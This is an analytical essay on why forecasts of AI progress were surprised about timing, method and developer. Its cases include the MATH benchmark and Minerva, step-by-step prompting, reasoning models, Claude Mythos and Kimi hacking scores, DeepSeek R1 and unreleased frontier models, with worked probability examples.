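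In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton now admits his prediction about the job was wrong. But AI can become able to read scans long before hospitals need fewer doctors, so an investigator should score predictions about the ability and the job separately.

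AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, four had failed, including Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code. The one that came true was that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

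Lists like these can't show which error is more common. The archive collects only failures. The ledger's settled cases are claims that something would happen by a certain date, which can fail only by being too early. Anyone who said in 2021 that no AI would reach 50% on MATH before 2025 was badly wrong, but would not appear on either list.

Company leaders have a motive to promise things early, and some of their predictions failed. Still, Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. The researchers who expected a Millennium-level result in about 2054 were wrong by 28 years.

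Forecasts seem most often too early when they are about general intelligence or changes in how people work, and most often too late when they are about how models will do on a fixed test with definite answers. Revenue is an exception, since even Epoch AI's fairly bullish forecasters expected only about half of the actual amount.

### Why so many forecasts ran late

In several cases, forecasters would have done better to rely more on past rates of progress, which counts against the explanation that they relied on them too heavily. Neither superforecasters nor experts in the 2022 tournament beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, although many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favored the rule. When Epoch AI examined the reasons people gave for their low Cybench forecasts, it found that some hadn't extended the trend at all. They had argued instead that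 the test was hard or that companies would avoid publishing high scores.

The main difficulty is choosing which trend to extend. Early in 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misread low scores. A score that doubles at regular intervals goes from 2% to 4% and then, after four more doublings, to 64%. Someone who instead adds two points per interval after the score reaches 4% expects 12% by then.

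Some forecasters studied computing power and investment closely and still expected progress to come later than it did, though others may have paid too little attention to both. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson each built a model that predicts AI progress from the computation developers will be able to afford. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, who found that both had been close on spending and on the price of computation. They had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 243-fold at the real rate and less than 4-fold at the assumed one.

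A shortage of relevant experts explains some of the pattern. Across the four AI questions in the tournament, experts gave the real outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. But the researchers who predicted 2054 were experts too. Steinhardt suspects that effort matters. The experts whose forecasts seemed slow to him in 2022 were giving opinions in hallway conversations, while those in the tournament wrote down numbers and had some money at stake.

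In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt thinks that some superforecasters ran out of time, and that the experts may have done better because they had heard of Minerva.

The Metaculus crowd in 2022 and Epoch AI's respondents in 2025 came closest. Most of Epoch's respondents had worked on or studied AI, but usually for five years or less. Those who expected machines to surpass human workers at everything by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. So close attention and a commitment to precise numbers seem to have mattered more than seniority or general optimism about AI.

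### A post-mortem of MATH in 2022

The MATH result is a good subject for a full post-mortem because both the forecasts and the technical details are public.

When the MATH benchmark came out in March 2021, Clark (2021) wrote in *Import AI 240*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, that "we're a long, long way from solving it". Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that at the current rate a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40%. Steinhardt, their co-author, was surprised that Hypermind's forecasters expected a score above 50% as early as 2025. The surprise in June 2022 therefore varied between people. The Hypermind forecasters had expected such a score within four years, so they were surprised by the timing. Hendrycks and colleagues had thought it would take new algorithms, so they could also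 have been surprised by how it was achieved.

Two versions of GPT-2 are enough to roughly reproduce the estimate that a model would need 10^35 parameters to score 40%. The version with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%, so each tenfold increase in size added about 1.3 percentage points. At that rate, gaining the remaining 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases. A line through the logarithm of the odds, log(score / (1 − score)), fits the same two models equally well but reaches 40% at about 10^19 parameters, which is 16 orders of magnitude fewer.

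The choice of line made little difference to a forecast for 2022. At 540 billion parameters, the size of Google's PaLM, the two lines give about 10% and 12%, close to Hypermind's forecast of 12.7%. PaLM scored 8.8%, so the forecasters were about right on what a much larger model could do without further changes.

Google made Minerva by further training PaLM models of three sizes on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, with the formulas preserved. It then had each model attempt every problem many times and chose the most common final answer, a method called majority voting. This works because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than to get it right. If the right answer comes up in 30% of attempts and no wrong answer comes up in more than 10%, the vote will usually be correct.

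| Parameters | PaLM | After technical training | With majority voting too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Even the smallest Minerva beat the 12.7% forecast without voting. The scoring rule did not cause the jump either, because Lewkowycz and colleagues marked all these models by whether the final answer was right. The scores rise fairly steadily with size in each column, so this was not an emergent ability in Wei and colleagues' sense. The sudden improvement came from a better method, which combined extra training that changed the models with voting, a form of elicitation.

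There were some hints of what was possible by the end of September 2021, when the contest stopped accepting forecasts. Hendrycks and colleagues had released a large set of mathematics exercises along with the benchmark, and found that training on it helped a small model as much as a 130-fold increase in size. But that comparison is in the November revision of their paper and may not have been public before the contest closed. OpenAI had shown that its models wrote better programs if they made many attempts and someone selected among them. Scores had also risen suddenly before. A commenter under Steinhardt's 2022 post recalled that scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

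But other evidence suggested the opposite. GPT-2's score fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when Hendrycks and colleagues had it write out its solution before answering. PaLM did not exist yet, and the main papers on step-by-step prompting and majority voting did not appear until 2022.

The four questions about avoidability then have these answers:

1. Some of the evidence was public, but important parts of the method were not.
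2. The public evidence favoured slow progress at least as much as a jump to 50%.
3. Predicting such a jump for every hard benchmark would have caused many false alarms. The video and altered-picture scores in the same contest hardly moved away from the forecasts. But a forecaster could have widened her distribution at almost no cost.
4. No forecast from the time that Steinhardt discusses came close.

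The forecasters probably could not have avoided being surprised by the jump, but they could have been less confident that it wouldn't happen. Few people had tried to improve the score by then, which was a good reason to give a wide interval. The commenter who mentioned LAMBADA thought even a score of 80% had deserved more than a 5% chance, though he admitted he was saying so in hindsight.

People who still expected about 13% in the spring of 2022 had a weaker excuse, because PaLM and the papers on prompting and voting were already out. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, the latest model OpenAI had made public, and it scored 19.1%. Anyone who had tried the benchmark on that model would have known before Minerva appeared that the forecast was too low.

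### Whether repeated errors are harder to excuse

A forecaster can put one early arrival down to luck, but as more abilities arrive early, she should increasingly suspect her method. Suppose she starts with a 50% chance that her method is sound, in which case half of all abilities arrive before her median date, and a 50% chance that it predicts dates that are too late, in which case 80% do. If arrivals are independent, the probability that her method predicts dates that are too late rises to 72% after two early arrivals in a row and 91% after five.

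In the summer of 2021, the first Hypermind forecasters had no such run of errors to learn from, so we can't blame them for failing to correct a bias that nobody had found. Open Philanthropy cites an analysis from that July of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too *much* progress.

A year later the warning was public. One participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament took the MATH result "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". Hypermind's forecasters had an even more specific warning about MMLU. In July 2022 Steinhardt pointed out that a model combining the strengths of two existing ones would score about 74%, while Hypermind's median for the following June was 72.5%. The forecasters had almost another month to raise their estimate, but it still ended up far too low. Their second error on MMLU meets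 the test for an avoidable surprise because the evidence was public and specific, a higher forecast would have had no downside, and the Metaculus crowd had already made one.

By the time of the December 2024 survey, the record was longer. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) had asked Metaculus users to predict the highest score before 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. A researcher who knew that and still put a Millennium-level proof 30 years away needed a good reason to think that success on competition problems is weak evidence of research ability. Todd had such a reason. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and he gave AI a 7% chance of such a proof by the end of 2027. His forecast was wrong, but an investigator can see which belief was mistaken. Many survey respondents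 may never have considered how competition results relate to research.

Knowing the direction of past errors doesn't tell a forecaster how far to adjust. Some of Epoch AI's respondents expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified because scores on most benchmarks they knew had climbed quickly once they started to rise. The adjustment should also be based on errors in similar questions, since the people who underestimated AI's test scores overestimated progress toward cheap hydrogen. The direction of the errors can also change. A forecaster in 2021 who added a few years to every AI prediction, because Simon, Minsky and the forecasters of driverless cars had been too optimistic, would have been even further off on MATH.

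## Surprise about how a capability would be reached

The people who forecast MATH scores in 2021 were about right on how well a much larger model would do. They were wrong about when scores would rise because they didn't expect Google to find other ways to raise them.

People were surprised about how a capability appeared if they expected it within the period considered but thought it would probably come by another route. Almost any outcome looks surprising if the routes are divided finely enough, so investigators need a rule for telling them apart. A practical rule is to treat two routes as different if someone watching for the first would miss the second. For example, outsiders can watch for a larger training run because it needs chips, electricity and buildings, but they would miss a capability reached through a better prompt, which needs none of these.

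Few dated forecasts give probabilities for how a capability would be reached, because forecasting tournaments and surveys mostly cover dates and scores. Investigators usually have to infer the expected route from what people measured, what they built and how they worded their questions.

### How a wrong route produces a wrong date

In an invented example, a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that a capability will come from larger training runs and a 10% chance that it will come from a new way of prompting existing models. If it comes from larger training runs, she thinks there is only a 2% chance that it will arrive this year. If it comes from prompting, she puts that chance at 50%, because someone could find the new method at any time. The capability then arrives this year through prompting. She had given that outcome a probability of 5% (10% × 50%), which is 4.3 bits of surprisal.

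| Question asked first | Date (bits) | Route (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 3.9 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Route | 1.0 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

She gave the capability a small probability of arriving this year, and most of that probability depended on a prompt. If investigators ask about the date first, the prompt is unsurprising given the early date, so she seems to have made almost no mistake about the route. But the route accounts for most of her surprise if they ask about it first. Investigators who always start with the date will therefore miss many surprises about how a capability is reached. They should also ask when she would have expected the capability if she had known the route.

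### One added sentence

In early 2022, language models were still poor at multi-step arithmetic problems, and with ordinary prompts larger models did little better than small ones. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after each question and let the model write out its reasoning. They then gave the reasoning back to the model and asked for the final answer.

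They mainly used text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. The next table shows its scores on an easier set, MultiArith, with different prompts. The model's parameters were the same throughout.

| Prompt | Score on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% |
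| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% |
| A sentence about splitting the problem into steps | 72.2% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% |
| A longer sentence found by automatic search | 82.0% |
| Eight examples with the reasoning written out | 93.0% |

A few months later, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) described the automatic search for the wording that made the model's own correct reasoning most probable.

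The content of the sentence mattered, since adding "Abrakadabra!" gave a score of 15.5%, slightly worse than adding nothing. The instruction to think in steps did not help small models, and it lowered text-davinci-002's score on one commonsense test from 68.8% to 64.6%.

Anyone who had expected this level of arithmetic to need a larger model was surprised about how it was reached. The evidence against that expectation was public. Reynolds and McDonell had published the sentence about splitting the problem in 2021 and shown it working on a simple sum, but had not measured it on a benchmark. Other researchers had been training models to write out their reasoning since 2019. Some evidence supported the expectation, including the finding that GPT-2 did worse on MATH when it wrote out its solutions, but GPT-2 was a small model. Researchers with access to the largest GPT-3 could easily have tried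 a dozen sentences on it, so they could have avoided the surprise.

### What a technique is worth in computation

Tom Davidson, who built one of the forecasting models that relied on computation, later helped to measure what such models leave out. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared techniques by their compute-equivalent gain. They start from the score of a model trained with computation C, add the technique, and estimate the computation C′ that would have produced the improved score without it. The gain is

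CEG = C′ / C

If training computation grows by a factor of g each year, a technique replaces log(CEG) / log(g) years of growth. The last column of the table assumes fourfold annual growth, and the other figures are estimates by Davidson and colleagues.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of answering | Years of growth replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times | 1.6 |
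| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some benchmarks | Unchanged | 2.2 |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times | 2.4 |
| Google's extra technical training for Minerva | Over 67 on mathematics | Unchanged | 3.0 |
| The same with majority voting | Over 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks | Over 64 times | 5.5 |

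Someone who predicted the growth of computation perfectly could therefore still be years off in predicting progress on a particular test. The Minerva figures are for the method that surprised the MATH forecasters.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate. Most of the gains they estimate are narrow. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, its instruction-following improved as much as it would have with more than 3,900 times the training compute, but its results on many other language tests did not improve. Adjusting the forecast for every capability by the same number of years would therefore be a mistake. Nobody knows how far the gains add up when developers combine techniques.

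### Training models to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In this training, the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it to make the reasoning behind successful attempts more likely. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. Scores also rose as o1 spent more time thinking. The improvement came from training the model to reason and giving it more time to do so, rather than from the much larger successor to GPT-4 that people had been waiting for.

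Much of the method was already public. A December 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues describes the benefits of reasoning in steps and of generating many answers. It also describes an experiment in which a model wrote programming puzzles with solutions, a computer checked the solutions, and the researchers trained the model on the correct ones. Davidson and colleagues predicted that researchers would keep finding such techniques and combining them.

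Outsiders did not know whether the gains would continue when a developer used far more computation for this kind of training. OpenAI could test this but did not publish the details, and other developers had little information until DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described a similar method in January 2025. An outsider in 2023 could reasonably have given substantial probability to "some way of training models to reason", but had no good grounds for predicting which way would work.

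By 2026 reinforcement learning was a well-known route to new capabilities, but its effects could still be large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the Chinese company's October model as its July model, Kimi K3, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out long tasks on a computer, rose from 13% to 67%, while the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, rose only from 47% to 52%. A forecaster who tracked only model size would have expected no change on either test.

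### Two routes to olympiad gold

In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and came one point short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into formal languages. AlphaProof then searched for proofs in Lean, taking up to three days on some problems.

People had good reasons to expect gold to come the same way. Lean checks every step, so a developer can reward a model automatically for a correct proof, while a proof in English needs an expert to mark it. The IMO Grand Challenge, which researchers set up in 2019, even required the AI to read the problems and write its proofs in Lean, so anyone who gave a probability for that challenge was forecasting only that route.

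In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with general language models. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and solved five of the six within the contest's four and a half hours. OpenAI credited general advances in reinforcement learning and thinking time rather than methods specific to mathematics. Tournament forecasters had given olympiad gold low probabilities, but these do not show whether the forecasters were wrong about how it would be reached as well as when.

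The companies had much better evidence than outsiders did. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, found that the best publicly available model scored about 31% on the same problems, too low for even a bronze medal. Outsiders knew that reasoning models were improving quickly at problems with numerical answers, so they should have assigned a substantial probability to a model succeeding with ordinary proofs. But they had little reason to be confident, because AlphaProof's result was still the best public one on olympiad proofs.

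Claude, also a general model, later helped produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, so it would also have been wrong to conclude in 2025 that formal proof had been superseded.

### Hacking skill from general skill

Someone worried about AI hacking might have watched for a developer that trained a model to hack. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and says it did not explicitly train the model to hack. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model's hacking abilities followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Those improvements also made the model better at repairing software.

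Anthropic tested how often models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser, found by its previous model, Opus 4.6, into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was accurate, but a score near zero was again a poor predictor of the next model's performance. One possible explanation is that an attack needs many steps to succeed in a row, so a moderate improvement at each step can produce a large jump in complete attacks, as it does with exact-match scores.

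Outsiders can't check what was in Anthropic's training data, and "not explicitly" is compatible with a good deal of security material in the general mixture. Moonshot's account of Kimi K3.1 Pro is more informative because the company measured the effect of removing such material. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding.

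Moonshot then tested the models on exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives these scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The removal cancelled 9.5 percentage points of a 57.2-point gain, or about 17%. Percentage points understate changes near the top of a scale, and in log-odds the removal cancelled about 27% of the gain. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but most of the improvement remained by any of these measures.

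This supports a weaker version of Anthropic's explanation. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security content in its general data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. He also says that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, which can be true even if it practised on security tasks among many others. The removal may also have missed some relevant material, since ordinary code and discussions of bugs contain a lot of it. So the 81% that remained after Moonshot's filter isn't necessarily what a model would score if it had learned nothing about security.

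Strong general performance does not always spill over into specific skills, either. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3, a July model, nearly matched the leading Western models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in British government tests of hacking. The article suggests that K3 may have learned from a stronger model's outputs, a method that might pass on some skills better than others. A forecaster who inferred K3's hacking skill from its general scores would have overestimated it.

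People came to Mythos Preview with very different expectations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* says that cybersecurity veterans had considered such hacking abilities science fiction, so some of them may have been surprised that AI could do this at all. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tracked AI hacking skill since 2023, described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, noted that the model was above the trend on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks, but thought this unsurprising for a larger model.

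The general link between coding and hacking was foreseeable, so an official could have avoided the mistake of watching only for specialised hacking models. The size of the jump was harder to foresee. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered about fifteen benchmarks and concluded that there had been a major advance in developing attacks. Before April, only people with access to the model could have measured that advance.

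### What a test of a released model can show

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, provided that lucky guesses and memorised answers have not inflated it. A model that does badly may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the way to draw it out. The score of 17.7% on MultiArith was measured correctly, but the same model could score 93% when prompted differently.

Testers can raise the bound by removing known obstacles. For example, a model that refuses to attempt a task gets the same mark as one that can't do it. When NIST, the American standards agency, compared Kimi K3 with American models on developing attacks, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. But they could not apply techniques that nobody had invented yet.

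This makes it risky to call an ability "new" just because a new model displays it. Investigators should first try the latest techniques on the old model. If the old model succeeds, the ability existed before the announcement and only the technique is new. Carlini and colleagues came close to this standard. They gave the new model the same Firefox test they had given Opus 4.6, and used the same simple program to run both models when searching for flaws. That is good evidence of a large difference between the models, although someone may still find a way to get better results from Opus 4.6.

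The same caution applies when every model seems to lack an ability. A forecaster who says in December that no existing model can do a task should add "with the techniques known in December" and give some probability to an existing model doing it the following year.

### Expecting a better method without knowing which

Predicting that someone will find a better method is much easier than predicting what it will be. Suppose researchers are working on 30 independent ideas for getting more out of current models, and each has a 3% chance of a large success this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 60%. Failing to name the method gives a forecaster who expected some success no reason to revise her beliefs.

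The general expectation passes the avoidability test for anyone forecasting after about 2022. The evidence was public and came from many separate techniques, and Davidson and colleagues had drawn the right conclusion from it by December 2023. Most predictions about a particular method would fail the test, because treating every promising idea as a breakthrough would cause many false alarms.

A forecaster can act on the general expectation by giving early dates more probability without saying what will cause them. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers similarly use a safety buffer, starting protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Suppose a company thinks that a model trained with 10^27 operations would be dangerous, and that new techniques might improve a model as much as 20 times more computation would. It would start its precautions at 5 ×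 10^25 operations. With computation growing fourfold a year, the precautions would begin about two years earlier. That may be acceptable for extra testing but expensive if the precaution is to withhold the model.

A cheaper option is to retest old models whenever someone publishes a good technique. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can still restrict it after a worrying result. But anyone can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the developer couldn't recall those copies.

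## Surprise about who would get there

People can correctly predict what AI will do and roughly when, but expect it from the wrong developer. They are surprised about who got there if they thought it fairly likely that someone would have the capability by then, but very unlikely that this company or country would.

A low probability alone does not show this, as in the earlier example of 20 equally likely laboratories. Suppose an official gives a Chinese company a 5% chance of being the next to match the leading American model, and gives the remaining 95% to a single American company. If the Chinese company succeeds, his surprisal is 4.3 bits, when he should have expected only about 0.3 on average. He believed the American company was ahead, so he has to explain why he was wrong.

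### Why Sputnik surprised the public more than the CIA

The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit on 4 October 1957. Americans panicked, and many accused the CIA of an intelligence failure. *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, an article by Ryan and Keeley in the CIA's own journal, argues that neither the agency nor President Eisenhower was surprised.

The United States and the Soviet Union had both announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, an 18-month research programme that began in July 1957. In December 1955 the CIA estimated that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 it estimated that they could do so that year. Eisenhower's administration had chosen the Navy's satellite project, which would not be ready before 1958, over an Army proposal that could have been ready a year earlier. Several advisers had warned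 that coming second would damage American prestige. Eisenhower therefore knew that the Soviets might win but did not think it mattered much.

Other historians are less impressed with the CIA. David (2020), in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target*, counts the Sputnik launches among the Soviet breakthroughs that American intelligence missed. The intelligence historian Vince Houghton told Code and Dagger (*CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents*, 2017) that agencies sometimes use documents like these to protect themselves from blame. Ryan and Keeley may well have picked documents that make the agency look good. But the estimates were written before the launch, so they don't reflect hindsight.

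Much of the disagreement is about how specific a warning has to be. The CIA knew that the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957, but didn't know the day. A CIA review the next year admitted that "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite", only that they could.

The public had less information, although the Soviets hid little. One of their scientists told the Soviet press that summer that the launch would come within months. The CIA had briefed only a few senior members of Congress, and William Minshall, a congressman who accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch", was almost certainly not one of them. So the launch surprised much of the country, but few of the people whose job was to know about it.

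### What DeepSeek had already published

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January 2025. In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, the White House AI adviser David Sacks called R1 "basically comparable" to OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier. Because o1 already existed, the surprise was about which other developers could build a model like it so soon.

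*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to make R1-Zero, which reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the company started with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. It next fine-tuned the model on reasoning and other tasks, and finished with more reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful.

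DeepSeek had already described V3, the model from which it built R1, in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024). On standard tests, V3 did better than other open models and about as well as GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report even named R1, because DeepSeek had used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason.

The same report included the famous figure of $5.576 million for training V3, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated clearly that this excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded the extra training that produced R1.

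### The reaction to R1

People who work on machine learning noticed R1 immediately. According to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), wider attention did not peak until 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store.

Share prices reacted late too. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell 17.0% and a semiconductor index fell 9.1% between the market close on 24 January and the close on 27 January. Fortune's *Donald Trump says DeepSeek should be a wake up call* (2025) puts Nvidia's loss at $600 billion and calls it the worst one-day loss on record.

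On 28 January the White House said that the National Security Council was looking into the security implications of DeepSeek's AI. Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) says that DeepSeek had shaken a consensus that America had a strong lead. Sacks now put that lead at three to six months. Internet Governance Project's *Reporter* (2025) recounts that the leaders of a House committee on China asked the national security adviser to review further export controls on the chips DeepSeek depended on.

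Some people were much calmer. A former OpenAI employee told ChinaTalk that R1 had not surprised him because he knew how o1 worked. He had spent months arguing with people who thought OpenAI must have used something more elaborate than reinforcement learning. Langan Riekhof and Lin, citing a February 2025 discussion at Stanford, write that R1 did not shock most AI researchers either. Both accounts were given after the event, so hindsight may have made them calmer than people were in January.

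### Why officials missed it

Langan Riekhof and Lin say that R1 shocked American policymakers because they had assumed China could not produce competitive AI at scale. In their view, officials held on to this assumption partly because they had too little contact with researchers in universities and companies, who had a more accurate picture of Chinese progress. According to a Hoover Institution summary, R1 had been "visible for months" in Chinese papers, patents and commercial activity.

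The other reason is a failure of imagination. American export controls had cut China off from the best chips, and China watchers did not consider that engineers might adapt their software to the chips they had. Programmers had known how to do this for decades, but they had mostly stopped bothering because faster chips kept arriving.

DeepSeek's own account supports the point about software. The company trained V3 with low-precision numbers, which need less memory and time, and arranged the work so that chips could exchange data while they were calculating. This overlap was especially useful on the H800, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower connections between chips. But DeepSeek published all this in December, and V3's basic design came from an earlier model. By January officials did not have to imagine the method, because they could have asked someone who had read the report,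 so the lack of contact seems the better explanation for why they were still so surprised.

Officials may also have overestimated their own controls. TBPN Digest's *RAND researcher on DeepSeek's real lesson, export control failures* (2025) summarises an interview with Lennart Heim of RAND. By this account, regulators set the limit on chip bandwidth wrongly in 2022, knew within a month, and took a year to correct it. In the meantime, Nvidia could design compliant chips that kept much of the capability the rules were meant to restrict. If so, China's hardware was better than people assumed, and some officials had known why for over a year. The controls still had some effect, since Fortune (2025) reports that DeepSeek admitted access to chips was its biggest bottleneck.

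Heim also thinks people misread the cost. American companies keep their training costs private, so people compared DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million with the $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave for GPT-4, but the two figures measured different things.

A rough calculation shows that the DeepSeek figure was real but not miraculous. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network, in this case 37 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is about

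6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

A model that used all 671 billion parameters on every token would have needed 18 times as many chip-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes a similar estimate that assumes slightly less training text. Its result is 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The paper concludes that the known scaling laws still apply to DeepSeek's model.

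This is compatible with Langan Riekhof and Lin's point about software. The estimate assumes that the chips ran at ordinary efficiency, which DeepSeek's software probably made possible on the H800. But anyone who was surprised that catching up with OpenAI cost only $6 million was mistaken, because that figure was not the whole cost.

### How much of the surprise was about how

Selling Nvidia makes more sense if investors thought that good models would now need far fewer chips, and market commentators at the time cited DeepSeek's claims of efficiency as one motive. Surprise only that a Chinese company could build such a model would not obviously have been a reason to sell, because a new competitor for OpenAI also needs chips.

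When Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it made no similar claim about efficiency, and Nvidia's stock fell only 4.6%. This suggests that much of the R1 shock was about cost. The evidence is weak, though, because other important news came out both times, and by 2026 investors had already seen one Chinese company catch up.

For officials, surprise about who would get there is hard to separate from surprise about how. They doubted that China could compete because they thought it lacked the necessary chips. If someone had convinced them in 2024 that 2,048 H800s were enough to train a model like V3, they would probably have expected a Chinese company to do it.

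Here too, how the surprise is split depends on the order of the questions. Suppose an official thinks a frugal method has a 10% chance of working. He gives a Chinese company a 60% chance of matching o1 within months if the method works and a 2% chance if it doesn't, so his overall probability of a Chinese success is 7.8%. The method then works and a Chinese company succeeds. He had given that combination a 6% probability, so it carries 4.1 bits of surprise.

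| Question asked first | Who (bits) | How (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 3.7 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| How | 0.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

Investigators will conclude that he underestimated China if they ask first about the company, but that he misunderstood what it takes to train a model if they ask first about the method. The second conclusion is more useful to him because it would also help him anticipate a small American company or a university doing the same thing.

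### Models that outsiders cannot test

DeepSeek published its methods and let anyone download R1, but the leading American companies now keep their strongest models to themselves. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen sources who know about the companies' internal debates told Mills (2026) that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some want future models to stay inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones.

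Her sources are anonymous, but the companies have confirmed parts of her account. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company called it a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks but had no plans to release it. Companies can also release a model while withholding some of its abilities from the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first.

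An outsider who tests every public model perfectly will still underestimate what the best existing models can do. Suppose, for illustration, that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, and that companies keep a model for eight months before releasing it. The best internal model can then complete tasks four times as long as the best public one. An outsider who knew the real numbers could correct for the average delay, but not for a model that a company never intends to release, and she could not tell which company has the best model.

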